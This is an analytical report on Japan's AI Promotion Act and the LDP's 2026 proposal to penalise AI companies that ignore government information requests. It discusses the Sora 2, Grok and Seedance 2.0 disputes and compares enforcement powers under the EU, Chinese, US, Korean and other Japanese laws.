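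Defamation, under Article 230, fits the harm better. It covers publicly alleging facts that damage someone's reputation, and a realistic fake can amount to an allegation that the victim posed for it. Tokyo police used it in 2020 to arrest two men over pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. The argument is weaker if the image is obviously fake, as when the request to undress the victim appears directly above it. The separate offence of insult does not require an allegation of fact, but it carries lighter penalties. A 2014 law against revenge pornography is of limited help because its definition refers to images of someone a camera actually recorded.

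Victims can also sue. Courts recognise a right not to have one's likeness used in ways a person should not have to tolerate, and celebrities have a publicity right in the commercial value of their names and faces. To sue an anonymous user, a victim usually has to request the user's identity first. Since April 2025, large platforms, including X, have had to decide promptly on requests to remove posts that violate someone's rights. This rule applies to X as a host of the images but does not require xAI to change what Grok can generate.

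Children have stronger protection under the 1999 law on child prostitution and child pornography, which also prohibits possession for sexual purposes. In a 2020 decision on computer graphics based on photographs, the Supreme Court confirmed that such pictures can be child pornography, but only if they depict a real child. The law therefore does not cover images of children invented by an AI system, however realistic they are. The hardest case is a real pupil's face on a synthetic naked body. Lawyers disagree about whether this depicts the child's own body, as the definition seems to require. With that question unsettled, Tottori Prefecture extended a local ordinance in 2025 to cover sexual images that AI makes from pictures of real children.

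All these laws apply mainly to the person who makes, keeps or shares an image. A developer could in theory be guilty of aiding the offence, but the Supreme Court set a strict test for this in 2011, when it upheld the acquittal of the creator of Winny, a file-sharing program widely used for piracy. Knowing that some users would break the law was not enough to make him guilty.

The Cabinet Office had looked into sexual deepfakes before the Grok affair, in one of its first surveys under Article 16. The survey, presented in September 2025, covered about 50 web apps that supposedly could make them. Only a few still worked. The others had broken the terms of service of the cloud companies that hosted them, and those companies had suspended them or told them to disable the function. By enforcing their own contracts, the companies had done more against these apps than the government could have done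 under the AI Promotion Act. But they cannot block software that people run on their own computers. The officials found more than 10,000 downloadable programs for generating images or video, some of which could make sexual deepfakes. They concluded that secondary school pupils could easily follow the installation guides in circulation.

A non-profit group that helps victims, cited in the survey, said the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. The number of cases it knew of had risen in March and April, presumably because people were misusing graduation albums. Most images circulated in closed online groups, so the Cabinet Office warned that the full extent was probably not visible. Unlike these programs, Grok was easy to use, operated on a network with tens of millions of users in Japan, and produced many results that were public. It also had an identifiable company behind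 it, which the government could at least write to.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance unveiled Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. It generates video from text and can also work from images and videos, which makes it easier to reproduce a particular character. ForkLog reported that clips of characters including Ultraman and the boy detective Conan spread on social media.

The government reacted within days. Onoda said on 13 February that the unauthorised use of copyrighted works was too serious to ignore, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026). The government planned to establish the facts and seek improvements together with the company. Kwaak (2026), in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters*, wrote that the government had "directed" ByteDance to act on illegal content, although the AI Promotion Act gives the government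 no power to issue such an order. A Sankei headline in OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026) called the government's move an investigation. Article 16 covers investigating cases of infringement, but none of these accounts reports that the government formally cited it.

In the United States, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, also accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale. AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reports that the company promised on 16 February to strengthen its safeguards, and presents the promise as a response to Hollywood. Disney, Netflix, Sony Pictures and others sent cease-and-desist letters, which demand that a company stop and usually threaten legal action. The association then sent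 its own letter, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association wanted "far more than general statements" and said it was still finding infringing clips on social media.

Nobuaki Yasunaga, the head of public policy at TikTok Japan, reported on Seedance 2.0 to the LDP's AI/web3 Subcommittee on 26 February, thirteen days after Onoda's press conference. An annex to the full text of the LDP's white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), lists his report but gives only the topic and his name. At the same meeting, the Cabinet Office presented its planned voluntary code on generative AI and intellectual property. Two months later, the subcommittee proposed penalties for companies that ignore requests.

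The evidence on what changed in Seedance is thin. Alves reported in *ByteDance limits Seedance 2.0 after Japanese pressure*, on the anime fan site AnimeNew, that an update blocked users from creating famous characters. Alves attributed the change to complaints from Japan, including one by the anime association NAFCA, but the site offers little support for this, and pressure from Hollywood's lawyers is at least as likely an explanation. By late March, ByteDance had begun releasing Seedance internationally through its video editor CapCut. It was adding safeguards at the same time, according to the OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026).

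### Did the requests work?

The LDP's claim that requests led to some improvement at foreign companies is plausible. The products did change, or at least the companies promised that they would. It is much harder to show that Japan's requests were the cause:

| Product | Japanese request | Company announces changes | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Made on 6 October 2025 | 3 October | Public backlash over copyright |
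| Grok | Disclosed on 16 January 2026 | 14 January | Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia, investigations in Britain and Canada |
| Seedance 2.0 | Disclosed on 13 February 2026 | 16 February | Accusations from Hollywood studios |

OpenAI announced its main change before the Japanese government had asked for anything. In the Grok case, it is unknown whether the change or the government's request came first. Only ByteDance clearly made its promise after the government had spoken, and it was also facing complaints from several of the world's largest film studios. The government's requests may still have influenced details that outsiders can't see, such as which characters a filter covers. But Japan was never the only country or group complaining, so these cases are a poor guide to how companies would respond if it were, for example if a service mainly copied little-known Japanese artists.

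The white paper also notes that Japanese companies have rarely enforced their rights against AI companies in court. One exception is the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, which all sued the American AI search company Perplexity in August 2025 over its use of their articles. In the Sora 2 case, the anime and manga companies only sent letters and made public statements. Suing a foreign developer is expensive, the law on a provider's liability is unsettled, and some owners may prefer to negotiate a licence. The small number of lawsuits therefore does not show that copyright law is too weak, but it does mean that Japanese courts have had few chances to clarify it.

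A penalty for ignoring information requests would have made little obvious difference to the two anime cases. The government's published request to OpenAI was about what Sora 2 produced, and a company could answer every question about its filters without improving them. ByteDance's Japanese affiliate did come to explain itself, though to a party panel, in a meeting with no published record. A fine could have given the government more detail, perhaps sooner, but it would not have changed whether the lookalikes were lawful.

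The Grok case fits the proposal better. The government had asked X for a plan and for answers to written questions, and as of a press conference on 16 January it had received neither. That does not necessarily mean X had refused. Press reports from that day do not give a deadline, and they cannot show whether X replied later.

No company is publicly known to have refused an information request under Article 16. The white paper calls for measures against "malicious" operators that do not comply but does not name any. The working group's draft of November 2026 also left operators unnamed, and it would be a guess to say X was among them. The lack of a known refusal is not strong evidence that companies cooperate, because the Act does not require the government to publish its requests or the replies. But without a known refusal, it is difficult for outsiders to check the LDP's case for penalties.

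## What the party panel proposed in April and May 2026

The LDP panel argued for penalties in one paragraph of *AI White Paper 2.0*, a fifty-page document that also covers factory robots, electricity supply and teacher training. The panel's stated reason was that Japan must not have less information than other countries in an emergency. The paragraph does not mention anime or deepfakes.

### The hearings and the drafting

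The panel deals with AI and web3, a loose term for online services that run on blockchains. An annex to the white paper lists 26 meetings of the panel or its parent headquarters between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. Most covered a single field, such as defence, education or self-driving cars. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, presented his company and its plans for Japan on 29 October. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke on 17 March about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can.

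None of the listed topics is Article 16 or penalties. The closest are TikTok's report on Seedance 2.0 on 26 February and a session on 18 March about institutional reform for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The list includes only topics and speakers, so lawmakers could have raised penalties at either meeting or at another. OpenAI and X, the companies in the other two disputes, are not on the list.

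The panel turned to creators on 16 April, a week before it met to compile the white paper. It heard from an association that licenses the copying of academic works, the publishing platform note, and unnamed groups worried about AI voices. The annex lists no anime studio, manga publisher or anti-piracy group. The hearings provide no evidence that such organisations were behind the penalty proposal, though these organisations have other ways to reach the ruling party.

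Seven outside experts formed the panel's own working group. Three of them, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, were among the five people who wrote the 2024 draft law, which included inspections and penalties, so it is not very surprising that the idea came back. The annex does not show who drafted which part.

The white paper does not name the panel's chair, and the other sources cited here do not establish who held the post in April. According to a party notice of May 2023, which nishio reposted in *AI web3 White Paper*, Masaaki Taira then chaired the panel's two predecessors, project teams on AI and web3, and Takuya Hirai headed the parent headquarters. Taira was digital minister when the government prepared the 2025 law, and his website carries the 2026 white paper. 日本時事新聞 reported that Hirai headed the headquarters in October 2026, by which time the party had renamed it.

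The first reports of the penalty proposal appeared on 23 April, the day of the compilation meeting. But the panel's overview slides for *AI White Paper 2.0*, dated April, refer only to strengthening the enforcement of Article 16 and updating the legal system, without mentioning penalties. Penalties appear in the full text of 19 May, which MLex reports the LDP released that day as part of a policy package called Digital Nippon 2026. The April reports presumably relied on a draft of that text. Asia Today's summary of 23 April closely matches the May version, so the party seems to have changed little on this point in between.

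### The paragraph on penalties

The panel wanted the Cabinet Office to study "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" for operators that act in bad faith and ignore requests under Article 16. It gave no amount, procedure or deadline. Elsewhere in the white paper it gave specific figures, calling for investment of about 1 trillion yen in AI for science over five years and AI training for 3,000 teachers that summer. This suggests that the panel had not worked out a penalty or did not want to commit to one.

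The Japanese original, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, describes these operators as 悪質な (*akushitsu na*), which can mean malicious, in bad faith or egregious. The panel may have thought this was true of any company that ignores the government. Or it may have wanted penalties only for the worst refusals, in which case a company that answered late, or withheld a trade secret and explained why, would probably face little risk of a penalty. The white paper has no definition that settles which reading is correct.

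It is also unclear which "requests" (要請) the panel meant. After asking for stronger measures, it described investigations, guidance, advice and the provision of information under Article 16 together before turning to information requests "in particular", so the wording could cover guidance as well. For example, the Cabinet Office might ask a company how its video filter works and then advise it to block a certain character. A penalty for ignoring the question would leave the company free to run its service as before, but a penalty for ignoring the advice would let officials decide how the service works. That would be a much bigger change to a law that relies on voluntary guidance.

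The Diet's 2025 resolutions give the wider reading some support. Both committees had asked for "effective measures" against companies that did not respond to guidance or advice, and the panel's request is similar except that it mentions penalties. However, the panel's main argument was about information, which makes the narrower reading more likely. Asia Today also interpreted the proposal as a penalty for businesses that ignore requests for reports or information.

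The panel argued that Article 16 is the Cabinet Office's main means of establishing the facts quickly, informing the public and responding when a problem begins to appear. It wrote that Japan must not suffer an "information disadvantage" in an emergency compared with the United States, Europe and China, which it said have broad powers under AI-related laws. The concern closely resembles a scenario in the 2024 draft in which an American developer deals first with regulators that have legal powers over it.

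The panel did not cite any of these foreign laws, and its comparison is least convincing for the United States. The opening chapter of the same white paper describes American policy as deregulation, and the American government had already revoked the executive order that the 2024 draft relied on. American officials may still learn about a problem first, because many leading developers are headquartered in the United States and deal with the government regularly. A Japanese penalty might reduce that advantage but would not remove it.

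The panel described Article 16 as a tool for the first signs of trouble, but the article provides for analysing cases in which people's rights have already been infringed. The panel did not ask the government to change that condition. If the Cabinet Office only added a penalty to the existing article, it could be unable to use the article early in an emergency, when it most needed answers.

The panel wanted the Cabinet Office to make active use of Article 16 as it stood, without waiting for penalties. It also wanted the office to ensure that the article would work in situations that could seriously affect people's rights, the economy or society.

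### Legislating before serious harm

The paragraph on penalties is in a chapter on "designing trust". The panel argued that people will use AI with confidence only if rules, technical controls and users' own knowledge support each other. Technical controls include testing models, auditing them and tracing how they reached a result. The panel thought the usual debate about more or less regulation was too narrow for this. In the same chapter, it also praised the soft-law approach of the 2025 law as a model that other countries were referring to.

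The panel called its approach to rulemaking "responsible agile governance". "Agile" is a term from software development, where teams release a product early and revise it in short cycles. Guidelines suit this approach because officials can change them without a vote in the Diet. The panel wanted to keep using guidelines, but also wanted lawmakers to review statutes continuously and update them quickly.

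It contrasted this with the conventional practice of starting work on a law only once the "legislative facts" (立法事実) are clear. Japanese lawyers use this term for the circumstances that show why a law is necessary. The panel said this practice amounted to waiting for a serious accident or serious harm, and argued that AI was changing too fast for Japan to continue with it.

Equating the two is a little unfair, since a near miss or a credible forecast can also show that a law is necessary. But the panel had a point about timing. The AI Promotion Act took about ten months to prepare and pass, while clips from Sora 2 spread within days. A duty to answer questions is also easier to justify in advance than a ban, because lawmakers do not have to predict which harm will occur. However, a law that punishes people must define exactly what it punishes. The government's experts had warned in 2024 that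 this takes time, and the panel did not explain how lawmakers could do it both quickly and precisely.

Besides copied characters, the panel was concerned about harm from AI agents. It expected agents to make purchases, sign contracts and help in hospitals, and warned that their errors could affect people's lives, bodies and property, or even national security. The panel also worried about Japan's industrial strategy. Japan wants to concentrate on robots and on AI for particular industries, but these products depend on general models, whose safety the panel considered an unsolved problem. For example, if a Japanese manufacturer's robots failed because of a fault in a foreign model, only the model's developer might be able to explain why.

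### Cyberattacks and Mythos

The panel's two most concrete examples of new dangers came from Anthropic. In November 2025, the company said it had detected and stopped what it described as the first large-scale cyber-espionage operation in which AI did most of the work by itself. In April 2026, as the panel was finishing its hearings, it emerged that Anthropic's new model Mythos could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from general release for security reasons.

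The panel feared that attackers might exploit such abilities before defenders did. It called much stronger cyber defence a precondition for the rest of its programme and gave most of the resulting tasks to the National Cybersecurity Office, part of the Cabinet Secretariat. The office was to start checking the systems of government agencies and critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities before a new cyber defence law took full effect. It was also to test plans for keeping services running during an attack and agree with companies on how to share warnings. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, was to organise industry-wide exercises and an early-warning system.

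For Mythos in particular, the panel wanted the whole government to help banks and infrastructure operators improve their defences. It also recommended that officials systematically collect developers' threat reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Companies publish these documents voluntarily.

The white paper discusses Mythos in the same section as the penalty proposal but does not directly link the two. The model does make the fear of an information disadvantage easier to understand. A private foreign company had a tool for finding flaws in widely used software, and Japan had good reason to want details before an attacker acquired something similar. But the two examples are weak arguments for penalties. Anthropic itself announced the espionage operation, and the panel did not suggest that the company had refused to answer questions about Mythos. Article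 16 would also have been an awkward basis for such questions, because a model's ability to find vulnerabilities does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

The panel had already proposed a cooperative way to get this kind of information. In its urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, it called for developers around the world to be able to commission the AI Safety Institute to evaluate their most advanced models before release. The panel also wanted the institute to sign cooperation agreements with the main developers and improve its ability to assess cyber risks. The white paper repeated the call for a stronger institute, using the British AI Security Institute as the benchmark and proposing salaries high enough to attract technical experts from abroad.

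The government could learn much more from testing a model before release than from a written reply after an incident. But testing would depend on the developer's consent, which is the weakness the panel wanted to correct in Article 16. The party remained interested in the subject after the white paper. At its first meeting, on 13 October 2026, the renamed headquarters questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI, according to 日本時事新聞.

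### Copyright, safety reports and staff

Press accounts tended to combine the penalty proposal with other parts of the white paper. Four recommendations bear on how the government would supervise AI companies under the 2025 law, and only one of them mentions penalties:

| Subject | What the panel asked for | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requests | A study of more effective measures, including penalties | Bad-faith operators that do not comply with Article 16 requests |
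| Copyright | Active requests for explanations and reports, followed by guidance, advice or other existing measures | Services that frequently generate infringing material |
| Safety reports | Continued study of whether they are necessary | Providers of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure |
| Staff | At least twice as many people | The Cabinet Office's AI policy office |

The copyright recommendation comes from a different chapter, on creative work. In the Japanese text, the Cabinet Office is to ask companies to explain how they prevent lookalikes and what is in their training data, and to report on what they are doing about the problem. The provisional English translation is slightly stronger because it also has the office ask companies to take preventive measures, but the Japanese text prevails.

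The panel tried not to take sides between copyright holders and AI companies. It noted that generative AI helps understaffed studios, and warned that an endless dispute could hollow out both industries. It regarded lawsuits and licences as complementary, since some foreign rights holders were winning licence deals while others went to court. So it also recommended model contracts, trials of technology for managing data and dividing payments, and an inquiry into what prevents rights holders from enforcing their rights. For performers, it wanted the government to tell the public that an AI imitation of someone's voice can be illegal, and to keep discussing whether a new law was needed.

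The recommendations on copyright and penalties are connected in practice. If a video service ignored questions about its training data that the Cabinet Office had asked under Article 16, it could face whatever penalty the government introduced. But the penalty would be for failing to answer, not for the lookalikes.

The panel was more cautious about safety reports than its predecessor. The LDP's 2024 white paper had asked for a legal framework for the riskiest models. Two years later, the panel wanted the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether providers of especially important AI should report on how they ensure safety. It described these providers by their importance to society, whereas the 2024 draft had focused on a model's scale or purpose, so a widely used system of average ability might qualify. This recommendation, which Asia Today did not mention, is closer than the penalty paragraph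 to the new duties that the government outlined in November 2026.

The staffing recommendation was the most definite of the four. The panel wanted the government to "swiftly" (速やかに) double the AI policy office, in both authorised posts and actual staff, and to increase its budget. The office serves as the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters and administers the 2025 law. The panel also suggested gradually merging some of the office's functions with those of the Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT projects. The white paper does not give the office's current size. Extra staff would help even without any penalty, since people are needed to write requests, understand the answers and notice missing replies.

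### The press accounts and the reactions

The story reached English-speaking readers through UPI's translation of an article in Asia Today, a South Korean outlet that relied on Japanese media reports. The article was fairly accurate for a secondhand account. It described the penalties as something for the government to study and separated them from the more active approach to copyright. Its headline was less accurate, presenting the penalties as a response to "deepfakes, piracy". The article also stated that operators should be "required" to explain their safeguards, although the panel only wanted the Cabinet Office to ask them for explanations more actively.

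CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* made a more serious mistake by reporting that the penalties would apply to companies that fail to follow guidelines under the AI law. The government issued its guidelines under Article 13, and Clifford Chance stressed in the same month that they create no binding obligations. Penalties for ignoring them would have made their advice about watermarks and training data binding on every company that uses AI. The panel's proposal was much narrower and concerned only companies that the government had approached. MLex's reference to fines was a smaller overstatement, because a fine is the most likely penalty for a company.

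The penalty proposal is loosely connected with deepfakes. The panel mentioned them, together with copyright infringement, as examples of already visible harm at the start of the section that contains the proposal. The LDP's joint project team on deepfakes did the party's detailed work on deepfake fraud, and issued separate recommendations on fraudulent advertisements on 19 May, the date of the white paper. The team cited police figures of 9,538 cases of investment fraud through social media in 2025, with losses of 127.47 billion yen. Both figures had risen by about half in a year, but they cover all such fraud, not just cases involving deepfakes. Some advertisements made it look as if Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was recommending investments on the government's behalf.

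The LDP panel's penalties would apply to companies that failed to cooperate with the state. The Justice Ministry's expert panel, by contrast, was concerned with people who use generative AI to copy someone's voice or likeness (Sekiguchi, *Japan's justice ministry sets civil-law panel on AI-era voice, portrait rights*, 2026).

Asia Today and MLex did not quote any minister, company or creators' group on the penalty proposal, but both accounts were short, so this is little evidence of how these groups received it. Judging by the January 2025 consultation, the Japan Association of New Economy would have had the same reason to oppose penalties as it did then, while SoftBank might have welcomed penalties that applied equally to its foreign competitors.

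Creators' groups had less reason to welcome the panel's proposal than the headlines implied. The record companies, for instance, had wanted to receive information about training data themselves. Under the proposal, developers would give it to the Cabinet Office, and the white paper does not provide for the office to share it with rights holders.

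## What a penalty for ignoring a request would need, and the arguments about it

An amendment could not simply fine companies for violating Article 16, because that article gives tasks only to the state. Article 7 does apply to companies, but its wording, "must cooperate", is too vague to support a penalty. For example, a company that answered four out of five questions could not tell whether it had committed an offence.

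This drafting problem is also a constitutional one. Article 31 of Japan's constitution allows punishment only under a procedure established by law, and Article 73 bars the Cabinet from creating penalties by order unless a statute authorises it. In a 1975 case about a Tokushima city ordinance, the Supreme Court asked whether a person of ordinary judgement could tell from the text if the ordinance applied to a particular act.

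### What the statute has to define

A punishable version of the information request would have to settle five points:

- *Duty*: what the company must report, and whether a late, partial or evasive answer counts as a refusal.
- *Addressee*: who must answer when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs the website.
- *Trigger*: whether officials may ask only after an infringement, or already when there is a risk of one.
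- *Procedure*: who issues the demand, how it reaches the company, how long the company has and how it can object.
- *Sanction*: the type of penalty and its maximum.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to hear from a company before imposing a burden on it, but Article 3 exempts demands for reports and documents. Unless the AI law had its own procedural safeguards, a company might have no formal chance to object before the deadline, although it could still challenge the demand in court.

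The state may punish people for refusing to cooperate with its inspectors. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Kawasaki trader who had refused a tax inspection and invoked the right to silence. One of its reasons was that the inspectors were assessing tax, not looking for crimes. That distinction is harder to maintain when an inquiry concerns copied characters, because copyright infringement is a crime in Japan, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. An engineer who truthfully explained how her company had collected its training data might be supplying evidence against herself. Japanese statutes usually state that inspection powers are not for criminal investigation, and an AI law would need at least the same provision.

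### Two designs

In the first design, the law directly punishes a refusal to report. An official with statutory authority demands a report by a certain date, and the company commits an offence if it misses the deadline or lies. This design is quick, and it fits the panel's concern about lacking information in an emergency.

In the second design, the authority first recommends that the company do something. If the company fails to comply without good reason, the authority orders it to comply, and only disobeying that order is an offence. The company gets a warning and a chance to explain itself, and any prosecutor has a specific written order to compare with what the company did. The disadvantage is that each step takes time.

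How far officials can escalate depends on the company's underlying duty. If the duty is only to answer questions, the last step is an order to answer them. But if the duty is to prevent copies, officials can order the company to change its product. They would first have to decide what counts as a copy, a question copyright law leaves to the courts.

Lawmakers can combine the two designs, with a small direct penalty for ignoring a request and a ladder with larger penalties for unsafe conduct. The government's November 2026 draft has elements of both, since it would penalize ignoring demands for reports as well as disobeying orders.

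### An image service that does not answer

Suppose a company in Singapore runs an image generator with 300,000 subscribers in Japan. The company has a Japanese-language website but no office, staff or bank account in Japan. The generator's pictures often resemble the characters of one manga. On 1 March the Cabinet Office writes to ask whether the company trained its model on the manga, which filters it uses and how it handles complaints. The letter asks for a reply by 31 March, but the company does not reply.

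Under the present law, the Cabinet Office can send a reminder, offer guidance or perhaps announce publicly that the company has not replied, but the state can do nothing further. The office's legal basis for asking is also uncertain, because Article 16 covers cases in which an infringement has occurred, and whether these pictures infringe copyright may depend on the training data it is asking about. The manga's publisher can sue in Japan, because Japanese courts can hear claims arising from business that a foreign company does there.

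**With a direct penalty**, the Cabinet Office would start again with a formal demand. It could not rely on the e-mail of 1 March, because a compulsory demand is an exercise of state power, and sending one into another country can require that country's consent. Japanese statutes provide for delivery through consular channels or, if these fail, by public notice, which typically takes effect after six weeks for a recipient abroad. If the company then missed the new deadline, it would be committing an offence. Comparable laws set a maximum fine of 500,000 yen (about 3,100 dollars) for such an offence.

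Convicting the company would also be difficult. Under Article 271 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a prosecution lapses if the court cannot serve the indictment within two months, and a company with no presence in Japan is hard to serve. An administrative fine would avoid the criminal trial but would still be hard to collect, because courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties and this company has no assets in Japan to seize.

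**With a ladder**, the Cabinet Office might recommend in May that the company answer the request. It could issue an order in the summer, after giving the company time to explain itself, and refer the matter to prosecutors in the autumn. The maximum fine might be higher, at 100 million yen, which would be harder to ignore but no easier to collect. If the law also allowed orders about the service, the office could order the company to block the manga's characters, but by then the pictures would have been circulating for more than half a year.

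For this company, the choice between the designs therefore matters less than whether Japanese authorities have anyone to serve with legal papers and any assets to seize. The result would be different for OpenAI or Google, which have Japanese subsidiaries and many business customers in the country.

### Penalties in three other Japanese laws

Parliament has already passed laws with penalties for digital companies that ignore the government. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information covers almost any business that handles personal data. The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, requires large social networks and video sites to respond promptly to complaints about illegal posts. The Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since 2021, covers how large online shops, app stores and advertising platforms treat the businesses that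 depend on them.

| Law | Failing to report | Disobeying an order | Maximum for a company that disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Fine of up to 500,000 yen (Article 182) | Up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen (Article 178) | 100 million yen (Article 184) |
| Large online platforms | Fine of up to 500,000 yen (Article 36) | Up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen (Article 35) | 100 million yen (Article 37) |
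| Digital platform transparency | Fine of up to 500,000 yen (Article 24) | Fine of up to 1 million yen (Article 23) | 1 million yen (Article 25) |

All of these are criminal penalties. The last column covers companies separately because Japanese statutes often punish a company alongside the employee who committed the offence, sometimes with a higher maximum for the company. In all three laws, failing to respond carries the lighter penalty. Under the first two, the maximum fine for a company that refuses to report is one two-hundredth of the maximum for disobeying an order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's November outline contains the same 100 million yen fine and one year in prison, so the outline's drafters seem to have followed a familiar pattern.

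The personal information law is the closest model for AI. Under Article 146, the Personal Information Protection Commission can demand reports and inspect premises. Under Article 148, it can recommend that a company stop a violation, and order it to do so if the company has no good reason for refusing and serious harm to someone's rights is imminent. It can skip the recommendation in urgent cases where such harm has already occurred. In June 2023, the commission used its milder powers to caution OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data.

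Article 171 extends the law to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Japan in order to offer them goods or services. Until April 2022, the commission could not demand reports from such companies or give them orders backed by penalties. The Diet gave it these powers by amending the statute, a useful precedent for the AI Promotion Act.

In January 2023 the commission also announced a criminal complaint against the operator of a website that published bankrupt people's names and addresses and had not obeyed an order to stop. A complaint only asks the authorities to investigate, though, and the operators of such sites tend to hide their identity. The case is therefore better evidence that the commission will seek criminal penalties than that those penalties work.

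The Cabinet approved a bill to revise this law on 7 April 2026. The bill does not single out generative AI, but the law firm Miyake (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI*, expects it to have wide effects on how companies collect training data, develop models and fine-tune them. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that the bill pairs looser rules for AI development with stricter penalties. The commission's plan for the revision, published that January, included a surcharge equal to what a company had gained from certain serious violations affecting more than 1,000 people. Such a surcharge would remove the profit from misusing data, but it would do little about a company that did not answer, because the commission would need the facts to calculate the amount.

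Under the two platform laws, by contrast, the government designates the large companies that each law covers, including foreign ones, so each company knows it has duties. Under the Information Distribution Platform Act, it has designated Google, Meta, TikTok and X, among others, and foreign companies must name a representative or agent in Japan when they register. The transparency law similarly covers the app stores of Apple and Google, and relies mostly on annual reports that the economy ministry evaluates in public. Neither law appears to have led to a criminal fine so far, which could mean that the threat works or that officials prefer to negotiate.

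Designation would solve the service problem for a company like X, but not for the image generator in Singapore, which is too small and too new to be designated.

### Do other governments have wider powers?

*AI White Paper 2.0* says the United States, Europe and China hold broad authority under "AI-related laws". This is right for Europe and China but only partly right for the United States.

The European Union has the kind of penalty the panel seems to have had in mind. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Article 92 also lets it test a model itself and require access to the source code. Under Article 101, a provider can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15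 million euros, whichever is higher, for refusing information, giving misleading answers or breaking the substantive rules.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, so questions about copied characters would be well within the Commission's remit. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 does not cover small websites that only use someone else's model, but national authorities supervise many of those sites.

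**China** has the most direct rule on training data. Article 19 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Authorities can suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation, and Article 20 lets them have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Blocking is effective against a company with no local office, but Japan could hardly copy it. Website blocking is hard to reconcile with the Japanese constitution's protection of the secrecy of communications, and the government tried and failed in 2018 to pass a law to block manga piracy sites.

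**The United States** has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum civil penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws impose fixed duties concerning catastrophic risks and don't give officials a general right to request information, for example about anime characters. 日本時事新聞, citing the working group's papers, reported that the state laws apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes a "systemic risk" from a tenth of that, 10^25 operations, and its power to request information also covers smaller general-purpose models.

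American officials have strong powers to demand information under laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, can order companies to file special reports on their business. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas. American authorities can therefore probably learn more than Japan's Cabinet Office can, but the panel was wrong to attribute this to AI laws.

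South Korea, which the panel did not mention, has more modest penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the science ministry demand documents and inspect a company when it suspects certain violations, and then order the company to correct them. Article 43 sets an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, for disobeying such an order. Article 43 does not list refusal to hand over documents as a separate ground for a fine. Large foreign providers face the same fine if they do not appoint a domestic agent, as the law requires. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

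South Korean lawmakers were already trying to change the country's AI act within months of it taking effect. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists nine amendment bills from between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, while another would exempt simple AI-assisted editing from labelling. This suggests that passing a law with fines does not settle how strict it should be.

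Japan's position is therefore weaker than those of the governments the panel named, but the comparison does not support every kind of penalty. The American state laws and the most demanding European duties apply to very capable models. Only the EU and China have AI-specific laws that clearly let officials ask an AI company about copyright and training data.

### Would a penalty make companies answer?

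One argument for a penalty is that companies ignore requests because doing so costs them nothing. An objection is that 500,000 yen is too little to matter to a large AI developer. SoftBank feared in 2025 that foreign companies would weigh a penalty against their profits, and if they did, one this small would be unlikely to deter them.

Japan could set higher amounts. Its smartphone software law, which took full effect in December 2025, sets surcharges of 20 per cent of relevant sales for some violations by companies such as Apple and Google. But a penalty based on turnover for not answering a letter would be hard to defend in the Diet unless the letter concerned a serious danger.

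But even a small fine can help get large companies to comply. In 2022 the government pressed 48 foreign technology companies to register in Japan, which the Companies Act had long required of foreign companies doing continuous business there. The maximum administrative fine was 1 million yen. After the Justice Ministry reported several companies to the court, the press covered it widely, and Google, Meta and Twitter were among those that registered that year. Large companies evidently dislike being in open breach of a law, even when the fine is small. Registering is much less burdensome than describing training data, so this example is encouraging but not conclusive.

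A statutory duty would also help companies that are willing to answer. A developer may have promised a data supplier confidentiality, or may hold personal data that it cannot share without consent. Japanese law allows personal data to be disclosed when there is a legal obligation to do so, and contracts usually make a similar exception. If the request is voluntary, the company's lawyers can reasonably advise it not to answer.

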